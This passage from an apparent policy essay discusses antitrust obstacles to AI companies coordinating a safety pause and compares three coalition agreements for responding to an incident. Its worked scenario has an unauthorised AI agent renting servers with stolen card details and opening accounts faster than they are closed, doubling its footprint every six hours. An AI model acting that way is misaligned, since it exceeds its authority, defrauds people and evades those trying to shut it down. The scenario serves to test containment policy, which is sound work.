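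Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that the government did not need to take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work could begin without a waiver.

The request was badly received in Washington. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the idea a ruse. By the time Law360 published *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies were seeking a broad exemption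 that would cover a coordinated slowdown as well as talks.

On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It probably gives the companies little legal protection, because the Supreme Court held in a 1940 case about oil companies that informal approval from federal officials does not excuse an illegal agreement.

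#### Whether writing the trigger down helps

A written trigger for a joint pause weakens the companies' legal position in one respect, because it makes their agreement easier to prove. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Felstead points out that a plaintiff would use these same details, along with verification and penalties for defecting, to prove that an agreement exists and what it contains. In the September lawsuit, an agreement has to be inferred from an essay and some approving replies, whereas a signed text would make it easy to prove.

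A vague agreement is harder to defend in court than a specific one. If four companies promise to "slow down when necessary", they could decide it is necessary whenever a price war threatens. A clause that applies only after a model has reached someone else's servers, and lapses once the model has stopped, gives a court much less reason to suspect this.

Precise terms also make it easier to get official approval. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but several wanted guidance from the agencies, for example through a business review letter. To get one, companies describe what they plan to do, which is hard if they have deliberately left the plan open, and the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to sue. A letter would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. The Defense Production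 Act offers stronger protection, which also depends on a written plan. Companies have a defence against antitrust claims if they act within a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervised. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used this to let competing companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, because developers who stop to obey the law are not conspiring. Congress shows little sign of passing one soon.

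A joint response to an incident should be much easier to defend under antitrust law than a joint slowdown, because a developer that warns its competitors about stolen credentials is not withholding a product from anyone. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over the waiver suggests. Developers could therefore commit to fixed duties to warn one another and save evidence with fairly little legal risk. They should leave it to governments to impose any duty to stop selling or training models.

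### One incident under three agreements

Suppose Ireland, Singapore, the United States and China have formed a coalition with their main cloud companies. A cloud company in Ireland finds an AI agent running on servers that the agent rented with stolen card details. Three hours later, a company in Singapore finds the same agent, which by then is running on 80 servers in total. The companies close its accounts as they find them, but the agent opens new ones faster, so the number of servers it runs on doubles every six hours.

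The coalition might have signed any of these agreements:

- *Fixed and automatic.* If an unauthorised agent is running in data centres in two member countries, the cloud companies disconnect both of the affected regions within an hour.
- *Fully discretionary.* If a serious AI incident occurs, the members consult and take appropriate measures.
- *Mixed.* A company that finds an unauthorised agent alerts every member within an hour, and all of them save their logs. If a second country confirms the finding, every cloud company blocks the agent's known accounts, cards and software six hours later, unless three of the four governments vote to stop this. Disconnecting a whole region takes a separate vote.

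| Hour | Fixed and automatic | Fully discretionary | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Ireland finds the agent | Nothing, because only one country is affected | The company tells the Irish government | The company alerts all members by hour 1 |
| 3: Singapore finds it too | The condition is met | Singapore asks for a meeting | The six-hour clock starts |
| 4 | Both regions go offline; the agent is on about 90 servers | Officials look for a time to meet | Companies prepare the block |
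| 8: Analysts find that the agent uses a modified Chinese open-weight model | Both regions are still offline | Washington suspects a Chinese laboratory, Beijing suspects an American test, and the first meeting fails | The same quarrel breaks out, but only China votes to stop the block |
| 9 | Both regions are still offline | Talks continue | The block starts; the agent is on 160 servers |
| 20 | The companies confirm that the agent is gone and reconnect | The members argue about who may see the logs | The agent is gone |
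| 27 | – | The members agree on the same block; the agent is on 1,280 servers | – |

On the sixth day, investigators trace the agent to an Irish delivery company, which had set it up to reduce computing costs. Nobody had told it to use stolen cards, and both governments' suspicions were wrong.

The fixed agreement produces the first response, based only on two companies' logs. But the response is too large. Everyone else in the two regions, perhaps including hospitals and payroll services, goes offline for 16 hours because of 90 servers. The agreement could also have produced no response, because its condition would never have been met if the agent had stayed in Ireland, however far it spread there.

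Under the discretionary agreement, the members know the most when they act, because they have the payment records and have identified the model. But they spend most of the time on a question they don't need to answer to block the agent, and the agent reaches 14 times as many servers as under the fixed agreement.

Under the mixed agreement, the members act on matching logs from two countries and the identification of the model. Their block recognises the agent partly by its software, so it also cuts off 300 servers on which a university and a bank are running ordinary copies of the same Chinese model. The servers take five hours to get back online. China had voted against the block because of this risk, and was right about it. The other members could reasonably accept the risk, because wrongly blocking 300 servers for an afternoon does little harm and so requires little proof. Under the discretionary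 agreement, the members make the same mistake 18 hours later, when they settle on the same block.

The mixed agreement does well here partly because the agent spreads at a moderate speed. If the agent doubled every hour, it would be on 160 servers when the response under the fixed agreement began and 5,120 when the response under the mixed one did, and it would run out of servers to rent before the members of the discretionary agreement reached a decision. If it were not spreading at all, the discretionary agreement would be the best of the three, since waiting would do almost no harm and would give the members time to design a narrower block. The cause of the incident also matters. If a hostile state had released the agent to cause disruption, taking two cloud regions offline under the fixed agreement would have helped that state.

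### Objections from both sides

Supporters of fixed triggers can object that the discretionary part undoes the credibility of the fixed part. A government can keep every promise that anyone can check by making the phone call within an hour, saving its logs and attending the meeting, and still vote against doing anything else. Its partners know this in advance, so they will hesitate to rely on it for the most important responses. A hotline may even make things worse if politicians cite it as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

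This objection is largely right about drastic measures. The mixed agreement does not make China or the United States more likely to agree to disconnect a cloud region. But it does make the small steps more reliable, and they may be enough if they happen early. A default also puts the burden on whoever wants to stop the response, though the Iranian case shows that governments that lose under a default can refuse to recognise it.

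Supporters of ambiguity can object that people can still game the fixed part. Anyone who knows that the block takes six hours can plan to finish in five. A company that finds an agent in one country may avoid asking its foreign subsidiaries to look for it. One answer is that people gain less by gaming a small response than a large one.

That answer doesn't work for the duty to report, because a report can lead to more than a phone call. Members can still sue, impose sanctions or retaliate, and a developer or government will consider those risks before it reports an incident. The more the members might do at their discretion, the stronger the temptation to break the fixed duty. The EU's code of practice states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the AI Office still investigated OpenAI after the company reported the break-in at Hugging Face. A coalition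 would have to go further, for instance by barring members from using the contents of an alert as evidence against whoever sent it. Members could still punish the sender using evidence they had found themselves.
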